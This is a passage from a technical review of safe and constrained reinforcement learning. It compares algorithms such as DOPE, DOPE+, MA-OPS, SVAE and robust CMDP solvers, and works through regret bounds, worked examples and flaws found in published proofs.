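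$$\tilde c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + \beta_c(s,a) + H\sum_{s'} \beta_P(s,a,s'),$$

where $\beta_c$ is a Hoeffding radius for the cost and

$$\beta_P(s,a,s') = \sqrt{\frac{4\hat P(1-\hat P)L}{N}} + \frac{14L}{3N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2SAHK}{\delta}.$$

This radius comes from Bernstein's inequality and is small for transitions that almost always or almost never happen, whereas OptPess-LP uses the same $\beta$ for all transitions.

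The agent is also optimistic about the transitions. Like OptCMDP, it uses the extended linear program to choose a policy and the most favourable transition model inside the confidence intervals. The policy must meet the budget in that model with the raised costs. This is still safe because the term $H\sum\beta_P$ covers the most that the policy's cost could rise if the true model were the least favourable one in the set. DOPE also adds a bonus to the rewards proportional to $1/(d-c_0)$. Together, the favourable model and the bonus encourage the agent to explore despite the raised costs.

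DOPE follows the baseline for a fixed number of episodes instead of testing whether it can leave. This number is of order $S^2AH^4/(d-c_0)^2$, so halving the slack $d-c_0$ makes the phase four times as long. In the ten-state problem, if each action leads to all ten states with equal probability, the baseline meets DOPE's raised budget after about 12 million visits to each state and action on its path, compared with 140 million for OptPess-LP. DOPE's regret bound is also smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

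The theorem guarantees safety with probability $1-5\delta$, not $1-\delta$, so limiting the chance of failure to 5% requires $\delta = 0.01$.

### What the DOPE experiments found

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and OptCMDP in three simulated problems, averaging 20 runs in each:

- **Three states in a circle.** An episode has six steps. Moving on is free and earns nothing, while staying costs 1 and pays 1, 2 or 3 depending on the state. The budget is 3. (The paper lists these payoffs as something to minimise, but then moving on would always be best, so it must mean rewards.)
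- **Video streaming.** A base station sends packets to a device that can store up to 20. The fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 per step and the slow one with probability 0.1. The agent should keep the device from running out while using the fast service on at most five of ten steps on average.
- **Stock control.** A shop with room for six items decides each day of the week how many to order. It maximises revenue within a limit of 3.5 on the week's costs, scaled so that each day costs at most 1.

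OptCMDP had the lowest regret in the streaming and stock problems, but it overspent in all three problems. DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget. DOPE's regret grew linearly with the number of episodes, $K$, while it followed the baseline, and then its growth slowed towards $\sqrt K$. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing steadily long after DOPE's had slowed, because it kept choosing the baseline. Bura and colleagues call its performance "singularly bad". A fourth method, AlwaysSafe, works only if the safety-related part of the model can be separated from the rest. It stayed within the budget in the three-state problem, but its regret kept growing linearly.

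The published formulas explain the difference in the three-state problem. The best policy moves to the third state, stays there for three steps and moves on at the end, which earns 9. The baseline is the best policy for a fifth of the budget, though the paper's appendix says a tenth. It earns 1.8 per episode, 7.2 less than the best policy. With a million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the baseline needs at least 7,300 episodes to meet DOPE's raised budget, a loss of about 53,000. OptPess-LP needs at least 220,000 episodes before it can leave the baseline, a loss of about 1.6 million.

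Baselines with less slack gave somewhat lower regret in the experiments, even though the factor $1/(d-c_0)$ in the regret bound grows as slack shrinks. This is probably because these baselines used more of the budget and so collected more reward while the agent followed them. The differences were small, so an operator with several safe policies need not search hard for the best one.

### A tighter margin for long episodes

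*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces DOPE's dependence on episode length. DOPE assumes that a wrong transition can change the cost of the remaining steps by as much as $H$ every time. But an episode's total cost is at most $H$, so it can't vary that much at every step. The variances over an episode add up to at most about $2H^2$ instead of $H^3$, so the paper's algorithm, DOPE+, can replace the factor $H$ in the main part of the margin with a multiple of $\sqrt H$.

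| | OptPess-LP | DOPE | DOPE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main factor on transition errors | $HS$ | $H$ | $8\sqrt H$ |
| When the agent leaves the baseline | When its raised cost is below $(d+c_0)/2$ | After about $S^2AH^4/(d-c_0)^2$ episodes | After about $S^2AH^3/(d-c_0)^2$ episodes |
| Main term of the regret bound | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/(d-c_0)$ | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/(d-c_0)$ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/(d-c_0)$ |
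| Main term in the ten-state problem | $45{,}000\sqrt K$ | $14{,}000\sqrt K$ | $4{,}500\sqrt K$ |

The numbers of episodes and the regret bounds omit constants and logarithms. If the slack is a fixed share of $H$, the regret bound for DOPE+ grows with $H$ as slowly as any algorithm's can, even without a budget, and is $\sqrt S$ times the best possible bound. But the bound also has a term of order $H^5S^3A/(d-c_0)^2$, which is about 200 million in the ten-state problem and exceeds the main term until about two billion episodes have passed.

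Yu and colleagues also found a gap in DOPE's proof, which assumes that once a baseline meets the raised budget, it will keep doing so. But DOPE's margin depends on the estimated variance of each transition, which can rise with new data. They fix this with a margin that depends only on the number of visits. The gap doesn't affect safety as long as the agent returns to the baseline when the program has no solution.

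An experiment compared DOPE+ with DOPE on a version of the three-state problem with 30 steps per episode, a budget of 18, a baseline cost of 15 and $\delta = 0.01$. Over 200,000 episodes, averaged over five runs, DOPE+ had lower regret and neither algorithm exceeded the budget. The plots start after each algorithm has stopped using its baseline policy, so they omit the phase in which a cautious agent may accumulate the most regret.

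This experiment is very unlikely to have used the theorem's margin. That margin contains a term of $10^4H^2S^2\ln^2(HSAK/\delta)/N$, which with these settings is about 39 billion divided by the number of visits. Even a policy that costs nothing would need on the order of 100 billion visits to each state and action on its path before it met the raised budget. The simulation presumably used smaller constants, in which case its record of zero violations is encouraging but does not test the margin in the proof. An operator who shrinks the margin in the same way loses the formal guarantee.

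### How much small slack has to cost

OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ all have regret bounds that grow as $\sqrt K/(d-c_0)$, so a baseline with a cost close to the budget worsens their bounds no matter how many episodes they run. Zuo and Stradi showed in October 2026 that most of this extra regret is avoidable, even when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the costs keep the same distribution.

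They start from S-OPS, a 2025 algorithm that has no separate baseline phase. Before each episode, the agent chooses a promising candidate policy using optimistic costs and then computes an upper bound $w$ on the candidate's true cost. If $w$ is above the budget, the agent runs the baseline with probability

$$\frac{w-d}{w-c_0}$$

and the candidate otherwise, which keeps the expected cost at or below $d$. This is the earlier mixture of a baseline and an untested policy, except that $w$ replaces the largest possible cost. In the ten-step problem with $d = 3$ and $c_0 = 2$, the agent's use of the candidate rises from one episode in eight at $w = 10$ to half of the episodes at $w = 4$ and all of them at $w = 3$. The agent thus collects data on new policies from the first episode, but it stays within the budget only on average over this random choice.

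For slack below 1, the original analysis gave a regret of order $\sqrt K/(d-c_0)^2$. Zuo and Stradi reduced this to $\sqrt K/(d-c_0)$ by using the fact that every run of a candidate also improves the estimate of its cost. The agent falls back on the baseline often only if the candidates' upper bounds on cost stay high, which they can't do once it has run the candidates many times.

Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a better baseline. Let $\rho$ be the largest slack that any policy has. The agent doesn't know $\rho$, but it can search for a policy with a large slack while using the original baseline to stay within the budget. Within about $1/((d-c_0)\rho)$ episodes it finds one with a slack of at least $\rho/2$, and it uses this policy as the baseline from then on. Its regret is of order

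$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\rho} + \frac{1}{(d-c_0)\,\rho},$$

and no algorithm that stays within the budget in every episode can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, as far as the dependence on $K$, $\rho$ and $d-c_0$ is concerned.

A rough count explains the second term. After $n$ runs of a policy, the uncertainty about its cost is about $1/\sqrt n$, so the agent needs about $1/\rho^2$ runs to confirm a slack of $\rho$. Between two runs, it has to use the baseline for about $1/(\sqrt n\,(d-c_0))$ episodes. Summed over the $1/\rho^2$ runs, this comes to about $2/((d-c_0)\rho)$ baseline episodes.

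The improvement is large when the operator's baseline is poor. Suppose $d - c_0 = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $K$ is a million. Ignoring other factors, the bound for S-OPS is 100,000 and the bound for MA-OPS is 2,200, of which only 200 come from the small initial slack. If $\rho$ is instead 0.01, so that every policy costs nearly the whole budget or more, the bound for MA-OPS is 110,000 and switching baselines doesn't help.

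### When every step has its own limit

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, also from October 2026, presents SVAE, an algorithm for problems where each step has its own cost limit. The agent keeps a list of actions that may still be safe. It removes an action when the lower confidence bound on the action's cost rises above the limit, or when it has seen the action lead to a state with no listed actions left. The agent plans optimistically among the remaining actions.

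SVAE needs no safe baseline, because it treats each action as safe until the data show otherwise. The resulting violation is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ in the worst case, but grows only as a power of $\log K$ if every unsafe action exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount.

The two-action problem shows where these rates come from. With a limit of 0.3 on every step, A is unsafe, and by the earlier calculation the agent needs about 185 plays to discover this. It overspends by 0.1 on each play, or 18.5 in total, and then never plays A again. If A's mean cost were 0.301, the agent would need 1.8 million plays and would overspend by about 1,800. An action just above the limit overspends less on each play, but the agent needs so many more plays to detect it that the total is larger.

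Strict limits can also make learning easier. If the only safe route has no random transitions, the agent can learn the route's value without averaging over chance events. The main term of SVAE's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{SAHK\,\mathrm{Var}^*}$, where $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy. When that variance is zero, the regret in a given problem grows only as a power of $\log K$. The bound has a separate term for the difficulty of learning which actions are unsafe, and the paper proves that no algorithm can avoid such a term entirely.

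Earlier methods that keep every step within the limit with high probability start from actions or policies known to be safe. One of them must also be given the set of possible transitions, because a single overlooked transition could lead to a state where every action exceeds the limit.

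## Planning for the worst plausible transition model

An agent may plan for the worst model in an uncertainty set for two reasons. The first is that it may not yet know how its environment works, as in E4's unknown states. In that case the set shrinks as data come in, and caution sacrifices less reward. The second is that the operator may expect the deployed environment to differ from the one where the agent learns, for example because a simulator is inaccurate or a machine wears out. More data won't remove that difference, so the set has to stay the same size.

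Planning for the worst plausible model lowers the reward in the two-action problem. Suppose action A causes an accident, with a cost of 1, on 40% of tries, so its average cost is 0.4. If limited data is the agent's only source of uncertainty, it eventually learns this rate, plays A 75% of the time and earns 0.8 per step. If the accident rate could be 10 percentage points higher after deployment, the agent has to plan for 50%. It can then play A only 60% of the time and earns 0.68 per step, however long it trains.

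### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set $\mathcal{P}$ and scores each policy by its result under the worst model in that set. If the set can have any shape, even computing this score for one policy is NP-hard. Most methods therefore use an $(s,a)$-rectangular set, built from a separate set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ for each state and action. An imaginary adversary can then choose the worst next-state probabilities for each state and action independently.

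Iyengar (2005), in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that backward planning works for such sets. For an agent that wants to escape from unknown states at the lowest worst-case cost, the robust Bellman equation is

$$C(s) = \min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,C(s') \Big\},$$

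with $C = 0$ in every known state. For reward, the agent maximises and the adversary minimises.

The adversary's choice of transition model is as easy to compute as UCRL2's optimistic one. In the earlier example, the next-state values were 10, 6 and 0, and the optimistic model gave an expected value of 8.8. The adversary instead moves 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst, which gives an expected value of 4.8.

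In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that some deterministic policy is optimal for these sets. If a policy depends only on the current state, an adversary that can change the model at every step also does no more harm than one that must fix it in advance. A plan made for a rectangular set therefore covers transitions that drift over time, as long as they stay inside the set. He also shows that the Bellman approach gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set is rectangular, either by state and action or, more loosely, by state alone.

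Rectangular sets can make planning far too cautious because they leave out dependencies between transitions. Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors and knows that exactly one is locked. Each step costs 1, and $\gamma = 0.98$. A rectangular set lets the adversary lock whichever door the agent tries, so the worst-case cost is 50, the cost of staying forever. But an agent that picks a door at random on every step escapes at an expected cost of 1.96. If it remembers which door it has tried, the expected cost is 1.49.

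Planning with a list of complete models, such as these two, avoids the problem. However, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a near-optimal policy for such a list is NP-hard in general. At $\gamma = 0.98$, with costs of at most 1 per step, this holds for any error tolerance below 23.5, even though no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 50.

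### How many tries an escape plan needs

Suppose an action has returned the agent from an unknown state to known ones on 90% of tries. At that rate, the agent stays in unknown states for $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ steps on average. If the uncertainty set has an L1 radius of 0.2, the chance of return in the worst model is 0.8, and the expected stay rises to 1.25 steps. With a radius of 1.6, the chance falls to 0.1 and the expected stay rises to 10 steps.

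The standard statistical radius given earlier, $\psi = \sqrt{(2/n)\ln(2^S SA/\delta)}$, determines which of these cases applies after $n$ tries. For 100 states, five actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is 78.5. The last column below assumes each step costs 1 and $\gamma = 0.98$.

| Tries (about) | Radius | Lowest chance of return | Expected stay | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 or fewer | 1.8 or more | 0 | No limit | 50 |
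| 61 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.27 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 3,900 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

With an escape budget of 5, no escape plan is feasible until the agent has tried the action about 77 times. The worst-case cost falls by only 2.3 between 100 and 10,000 tries, so most of the reduction comes in the first 100.

Nearly all of the width comes from the factor $2^S$, which allows for errors in every possible group of next states. If an expert can guarantee that each move leads to one of five particular cells, the factor shrinks from $2^{100}$ to $2^5$. The radius after 100 tries then falls from 1.25 to 0.50, and the longest expected stay falls from 3.7 steps to 1.5.

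Robust planning alone would not make the agent collect these tries. Suppose the agent has a second exit that works 70% of the time and has tried it 10,000 times. This exit's worst-case chance of return is 0.64, compared with 0.27 for the better exit after 100 tries, so a robust planner always takes the worse exit and never gathers more data on the better one. To gather that data, E4 relies on balanced wandering, and the UCRL methods rely on optimism about reward.

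### Narrower sets from prior knowledge

Bossens and Bishop describe three alternatives for states with little or no data.

**Bayesian sets** start from a prior distribution over transition models and contain all but a small probability $\delta_\psi$ of the updated distribution. In the grid example, $\delta_\psi$ has to be about 0.01%. Suppose the operator's prior for a return action is what a uniform prior would become after eight successes in eight tries. Before the agent has tried the action, the lowest plausible chance of return is then $0.0001^{1/9} = 0.36$, for an expected stay of 2.8 steps. With a uniform prior, the lowest plausible chance is 0.0001 and the expected stay is 10,000 steps. The prior therefore determines whether an escape plan exists. The 0.01% chance that the set leaves out the true model is also an average over environments drawn from the prior, whereas E4's proof requires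 it to hold in the agent's actual environment.

**Factored sets** let different states and actions share data. Each next-state distribution is a mixture,

$$P(s'|s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s'),$$

where the operator knows the weights $u_{sa}$ and only the $r$ factors $w_i$ are uncertain. Suppose every move in the grid fails 10% of the time, and a failure anywhere sends the robot to one of several depots, with the same unknown probabilities. Ten tries of each of the 455 unknown state-action pairs produce about 455 failures, which all provide data about one distribution. By the standard formula, the depot distribution has a radius of about 0.56. Since failures have a weight of 0.1, each transition distribution has a radius of only 0.056. With a separate set for each pair, ten tries would rule out nothing.

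These sets can be as hard to plan with as a list of models. Grand-Clément shows that evaluating a single policy can be NP-hard even with one factor. The difficulty disappears if rewards and costs don't depend on the next state, because each factor can then become an extra state in an ordinary rectangular problem. E4's escape plan meets this condition for cost, since every unknown step costs $c_{\max}$. The factors must still be found, and Bossens and Bishop note that current methods for finding them need a fairly accurate transition model to begin with.

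**Expert-built sets** combine a typical outcome for each action with a limit on how often something else happens. From the start, the expert's 10% limit on failed moves in the grid keeps the expected stay for a move back to a known cell to at most 1.11 steps. At the true failure rate of 5%, the agent would need about 15,700 tries to establish the 10% limit from the standard radius. The agent can narrow the set further by dropping local models that make its recent path very unlikely. Each test can wrongly drop the true model, so the operator has to include that risk in $\delta_\psi$.

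The agent can combine the expert's models by giving each state and action a set of all the outcomes that any local model allows. The combined set is then rectangular and the Bellman equation applies, even if the set for a state and action has gaps. If the agent instead keeps each whole map as a separate model, it can use facts such as the minimum distance between walls, but it must then plan for a list of models, which is harder.

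### Transitions that never settle down

A set built from data is valid only if the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose a door opens on 90% of the first 1,000 pushes and on 10% of pushes after that. A 95% Hoeffding interval for the door's opening rate, computed from the first 1,000 pushes, runs from about 0.86 to 0.94. This interval excludes the new rate, so the agent plans as if the door were reliable.

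Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, designed a version of UCRL2 for environments where some transitions are random and others adversarial, and the agent doesn't know which. The operator supplies an uncertainty set for each state and action. The agent first treats every transition as random and plans optimistically, while checking whether results are consistent with its estimates. If a state-action pair fails the check, the agent treats it as adversarial from then on and plans for the worst case in that pair's uncertainty set. An adversary that behaves exactly like chance passes the check, but does no more harm than the agent has already allowed for.

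Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret after $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt T$, the same rate as for UCRL2. This regret is measured against the best worst-case policy of an agent that knows from the start which transitions are adversarial. An agent that treated every transition as adversarial would need no checks, but it could lose a fixed amount of reward per step wherever the transitions are random.

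This algorithm has no cost budget, and its checks may come too late to protect one. At the door's old rate, five pushes in a row would all fail with probability 1 in 100,000, so five failures are strong evidence of a change. But by then, an agent in a room where every step costs 1 has used 4.8 of an escape budget of 5. Where transitions may change, a safe agent needs a set of plausible models that allows for the change before it happens.

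Recent work on online robust learning addresses lasting differences in this way. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) and *ORVIT* (2025) both let the agent act in a training environment but score each policy by its worst result in a set around that environment. With a set of size $\sigma$, the robust regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^{*,\sigma}(s_1^k) - V^{\pi_k,\sigma}(s_1^k)\right],$$

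where $V^{\pi,\sigma}$ is the worst-case return of policy $\pi$ and $V^{*,\sigma}$ is the best worst-case return of any policy. More data locate the centre of the set more precisely but leave $\sigma$ as it is. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) also considers a softer version, which has no fixed limit and instead charges the adversary a penalty for moving away from the training model.

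The agent collects all its data in the training environment, so it may rarely see the states it would reach under the worst-case model. The three papers' regret also counts only reward, so small robust regret doesn't show that the policies used in training meet a cost budget. A policy that met the budget under every model in the set would also meet it during training, because the training model belongs to the set.

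### The four solvers proposed for E4

Adding a budget to a robust MDP gives a robust CMDP. E4's escape plan is one of these:

$$\max_\pi V_\pi(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} C_{P,\pi}(s) \le d'.$$

Many papers also use the worst model for reward, which may differ from the worst model for cost. Bossens and Bishop proposed four ways to compute E4's plans and wrote that these would make the algorithm run in polynomial time. None of the four correctly computes the escape plan, as defined, in polynomial time.

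**Policy gradient.** The first proposal adapts a method from *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020), which introduced robustness to CMDPs. The planner simulates runs under the worst model, adjusts the policy in small steps to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. Russel and colleagues choose the worst model by its effect on reward, while Bossens and Bishop choose it by its effect on cost.

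The convergence proof covers only a local optimum. To extend it to a global optimum, Bossens and Bishop cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can fit its training data to any accuracy in polynomial time. But that theorem applies to a fixed data set, and here the worst model changes whenever the policy does. The accepted manuscript also has two errors that an implementer needs to correct. The objective adds $\lambda$ times the cost instead of subtracting it, and the pseudocode updates the running cost with the reward total.

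The second proposal uses a linear program like C-UCRL's and ignores uncertainty about transitions. This is reasonable in known states, where the estimates are accurate, but in unknown states it removes the protection that the escape plan is supposed to provide. With an estimated return probability of 0.9, the program computes an expected escape cost of 1.11, even if the data are also consistent with a return probability of 0.1 and a cost of 8.5.

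The program needs a correction in known states too. The budget on the right-hand side should be multiplied by $1-\gamma$, because the variables are shares of discounted time that add up to at most 1. The weighted cost can never exceed $c_{\max}$, so without this factor a budget larger than $c_{\max}$ has no effect. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a budget of 10 should appear as 0.2.

The third proposal, a dual program, writes the Bellman equation as a linear program with one constraint for each state, action and transition model in the set. As printed, the program maximises a value that the constraints bound only from below, so it has no finite solution. Minimising the value makes the program solvable, but the plan is then optimistic, because the value must be at least as high as it would be under any model in the set, and so the most favourable model determines it. In the escape example with radius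 0.2, the chance of return lies between 0.8 and 1. The program would use 1 and compute a cost of 1 instead of 1.24.

A correct linear program for robust MDPs is harder to write. One that Grand-Clément derives has a block of variables for every deterministic policy, and the grid has $5^{100}$ such policies, or about $10^{70}$. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a program that instead follows the successive policies of robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Neither program includes a budget.

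**Robust dynamic programming with a penalty.** The last proposal subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and solves the robust Bellman equation with this penalised reward. The equation in the paper maximises over transition models as well as actions, as UCRL2 does, but the planner should minimise over the models. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* points out that robust value iteration can't solve the penalised problem even if $\lambda$ is fixed.

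The equation uses one model for both reward and cost, so it can underestimate risk. Suppose an action leads, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, to a state that gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The worst-case expected reward is 0.1 and the worst-case expected cost is 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the correct worst-case score is therefore $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$. But in the combined problem the reward and the penalty cancel, so the action scores 0 whatever the probability.

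### Later solvers and a withdrawn guarantee

In 2023, Bossens addressed this problem with a robust Lagrangian method that chooses the worst model by its combined effect on reward and cost, whereas the earlier method used only one of them. A second method trains the adversary gradually by gradient descent, which avoids abrupt changes in the worst model. In the example above, the adversary is indifferent at $\lambda = 1$ but moves to a probability of 0.3 as soon as $\lambda$ rises above 1. Such methods therefore depend on $\lambda$ continuing to adjust.

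*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* also optimises the policy and the adversary against each other. If the planner can evaluate policies exactly, the error after $T$ updates is of order $1/T$, or $e^{-T}$ when the objective includes a bonus for randomness. These rates are for the penalised problem, and solving that problem may not solve the constrained one. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) explains that in an ordinary CMDP, if you take a weighted average of the shares of time two policies spend on each state and action, some policy has exactly those averaged shares. In a robust CMDP each policy can have a different worst model, so there may be no such policy, and strong duality can fail. A randomisation trick restores it, but changes which policies the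 agent may use.

In 2025, Kitamura and colleagues raised a separate objection to penalty methods, that gradient steps may not find the right solution even if the penalised problem has it, because the gradients for reward and cost can cancel at a bad policy. They proved this can happen with only two transition models. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the resulting policy can be at least 9.2 worse than the best one, when no single cost can exceed 50.

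Their alternative, the epigraph form, sets a target for the objective and asks whether any policy can meet both the target and the budget. If $J_0$ is the worst-case value of the objective, written as a cost to minimise, and $J_1$ is the worst-case cost that the budget limits, the smallest achievable target is

$$\min\Big\{ b \;:\; \min_\pi \max\big(J_0(\pi) - b,\; J_1(\pi) - d\big) \le 0 \Big\}.$$

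The planner finds $b$ by binary search over possible targets. For each target, it improves whichever of the two terms is currently worse, so it never adds conflicting gradients.

The guarantee for this algorithm, described earlier as the first for robust CMDPs, turned out to be wrong, and the paper now carries an erratum. The proof had assumed that gradient steps on the larger of the two terms can't get stuck. In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues gave a counterexample with three states, two actions and two transition models that are mirror images of each other. The policy that always takes the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for the policy that always takes the first. Any small shift from the worse policy towards the first action raises the cost in at least one of the models, and with it the worst-case cost. Only a large change in both states at once would lower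 the worst-case cost, so the method stays at the worse policy.

The epigraph form is still correct, and so is the objection to penalty methods. The 2025 experiments, which averaged results over ten runs on randomly generated problems with five constraints, also remain useful evidence. The epigraph method quickly found policies within all the limits in each of the three settings, while the penalty method failed to do so in some. An operator can therefore use the epigraph method as a heuristic and check the worst-case cost of the policy it returns, which is easy to do with a rectangular set.

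### What remains of E4's polynomial running time

The 2026 paper also proves that, even with $(s,a)$-rectangular sets, it is NP-hard to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP or to determine whether any policy meets all the constraints. So unless P = NP, E4 can't rely on a general-purpose solver to do either in polynomial time.

The result does not settle E4's case, which has one reward and one budget. With one budget, an agent can determine whether any policy is feasible by minimising the worst-case cost with the robust Bellman equation and comparing that minimum with $d'$. This takes polynomial time, so the hardness of checking feasibility must come from having several constraints. The theorem on near-optimal policies also requires an accuracy finer than 0.47 when $\gamma = 0.98$, while the E4 examples use $\epsilon = 1$. Still, no solver proposed for E4 so far has a valid proof that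 it finds the escape policy with the highest reward in polynomial time.

E4 does not need that policy if its escape plan only minimises the worst-case cost, the simpler option described earlier. The table shows how this affects the algorithm's plans.

| Plan | Method | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and exploitation in known states | Ordinary CMDP linear program | Yes |
| Escape at the lowest worst-case cost, rectangular set | Robust Bellman equation | Yes |
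| Escape with the most reward within one budget, rectangular set | Policy gradient, epigraph form | No valid proof |
| Robust plan with several different costs, rectangular set | The same heuristics | No, unless P = NP |
| Any robust plan for a list of complete models | Gradient heuristics | No, unless P = NP |

With the first two methods, the theorem's running-time claim holds, provided the proof gets the other repairs it needs. These methods give the operator less flexibility, because knowledge that links different states, such as a map with exactly one locked door, has to go into a wider rectangular set or into factors.

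The agent can handle several budgets easily if its escape plan assumes the maximum cost for every step. Suppose each step in unknown states uses at most 2 units of energy and causes at most 1 unit of wear, with budgets of 10 and 4. Both budgets then limit the discounted number of steps, to 5 for energy and 4 for wear, so the fastest escape is best for both. If the operator replaces the maximum costs with estimates that vary by state, counting steps is no longer enough. The operator can instead divide each cost by its budget, add the results, and keep the worst-case total below 1. This cautious method keeps the agent within every budget but may leave much of each one unused.

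Computing each plan for the grid, with 100 states, five actions and 461 sweeps of the robust Bellman equation, takes about 23 million basic operations, which is less than a second on an ordinary computer. But E4 plans again for every trip, and its theorem allows for more than $10^{33}$ trips before the whole grid is known.

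## Choosing between the two lines and testing the result

The constrained UCRL algorithms need far less data than E4, but most of them rely on someone resetting the agent after every episode.

| | E4 | OptCMDP | OptPess-LP, DOPE, DOPE+ | C-UCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One life without resets | Episodes | Episodes | One long run |
| Cost guarantee during learning | Expected discounted cost within $d$ from every state reached, once the proof is repaired | Positive violation of order $\sqrt K$ | Every policy within $d$ | Long-run average cost of every policy within $d$ |
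| Needed beforehand | Some known states, uncertainty sets, a short diameter, a safe return policy | Only that some policy meets the budget | A safe baseline policy and its cost $c_0$ | All transition probabilities, and a safe baseline that tries every action |
| Learning speed | Polynomial, but about $10^{31}$ visits per cell in the grid | Regret of order $\sqrt K$ | Regret of order $\sqrt K/(d-c_0)$ | Regret of order $T^{3/4}$ |
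| Planning | A linear program and a robust Bellman equation for each trip | A linear program with $S^2AH$ variables per episode | The same for DOPE and DOPE+, $SAH$ variables for OptPess-LP | A linear program with $SA$ variables per episode |
| Experiments | None | Overspent in all three small problems | No overspending in small problems | Within budget in small problems |

### Resets take the place of an escape policy

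An episode ends after $H$ steps, however badly it goes, and the next one starts where the operator knows the baseline's cost. An E4 agent has to return on its own from every state it enters, and then wait before exploring again.

The baseline's cost $c_0$ applies only to an episode that begins in the usual starting state. Following the baseline from an unfamiliar region could cost much more. A DOPE agent avoids this problem by choosing its policy before the episode begins and keeping it until the end. An agent that switches to the baseline partway through an episode needs an estimate of the baseline's cost from its current state, which is similar to what E4 computes for its escape policy.

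Resets can also add cost. Suppose the baseline costs 2 per ten-step episode on a budget of 3, the robot gets stuck in one episode out of 100, and fetching it costs 50. The true $c_0$ is then 2.5, so the slack is 0.5 instead of 1. The largest possible cost of an episode rises from 10 to 60, which widens every safety margin that depends on it.

### Sample bounds and regret bounds measure different things

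E3's and E4's theorems limit how long the agent takes to find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. UCRL's theorems limit the total reward it loses. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, worked out when one kind of bound implies the other, for agents that learn in episodes. If $\Delta_k$ is the expected reward lost in episode $k$, the two quantities are

$$N_\epsilon = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_k > \epsilon\} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k.$$

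A PAC bound ("probably approximately correct") limits $N_\epsilon$, the number of mistakes larger than $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

A regret of 1,000 after a million episodes could come from 1,000 episodes that each lose 1, or from a million that each lose 0.001. If a mistake is an episode that loses more than $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first agent makes 1,000 mistakes and the second makes none. An agent that loses 0.09 in every episode also makes no mistakes, but its regret after a million episodes is 90,000. Many PAC algorithms can keep accumulating regret in this way because they stop learning once they have a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best.

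A PAC bound implies a regret bound, but a weak one. Suppose an agent makes at most $1/\epsilon^2$ mistakes, each losing at most 1, and loses at most $\epsilon$ in every other episode. Its regret over $K$ episodes is then at most $1/\epsilon^2 + \epsilon K$. For a million episodes and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 20,000, while $\sqrt K$ is 1,000. Dann and colleagues prove that the resulting rate, $K^{2/3}$, is the best that can be derived from a PAC bound in this way. If the agent runs for longer with the same $\epsilon$, its regret may grow in proportion to $K$.

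A regret bound can't be converted into a PAC bound, because an agent can have a good regret bound and still make infinitely many mistakes. For example, UCRL2's confidence intervals contain the logarithm of the time, so the intervals for a neglected action slowly widen until the agent tries it again. No algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small $\epsilon$ and expected regret that grows more slowly than $K$ on every problem. To keep its expected regret low on every problem, an agent has to keep trying each action forever, and it makes a mistake each time it tries a bad one.

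The same distinction applies to overspending. A bound of $\sqrt K$ on positive violation allows 1,000 of the first million episodes to overspend by 1 each, and 10,000 of the first hundred million. An operator who can tolerate only a fixed number of serious violations needs a different guarantee.

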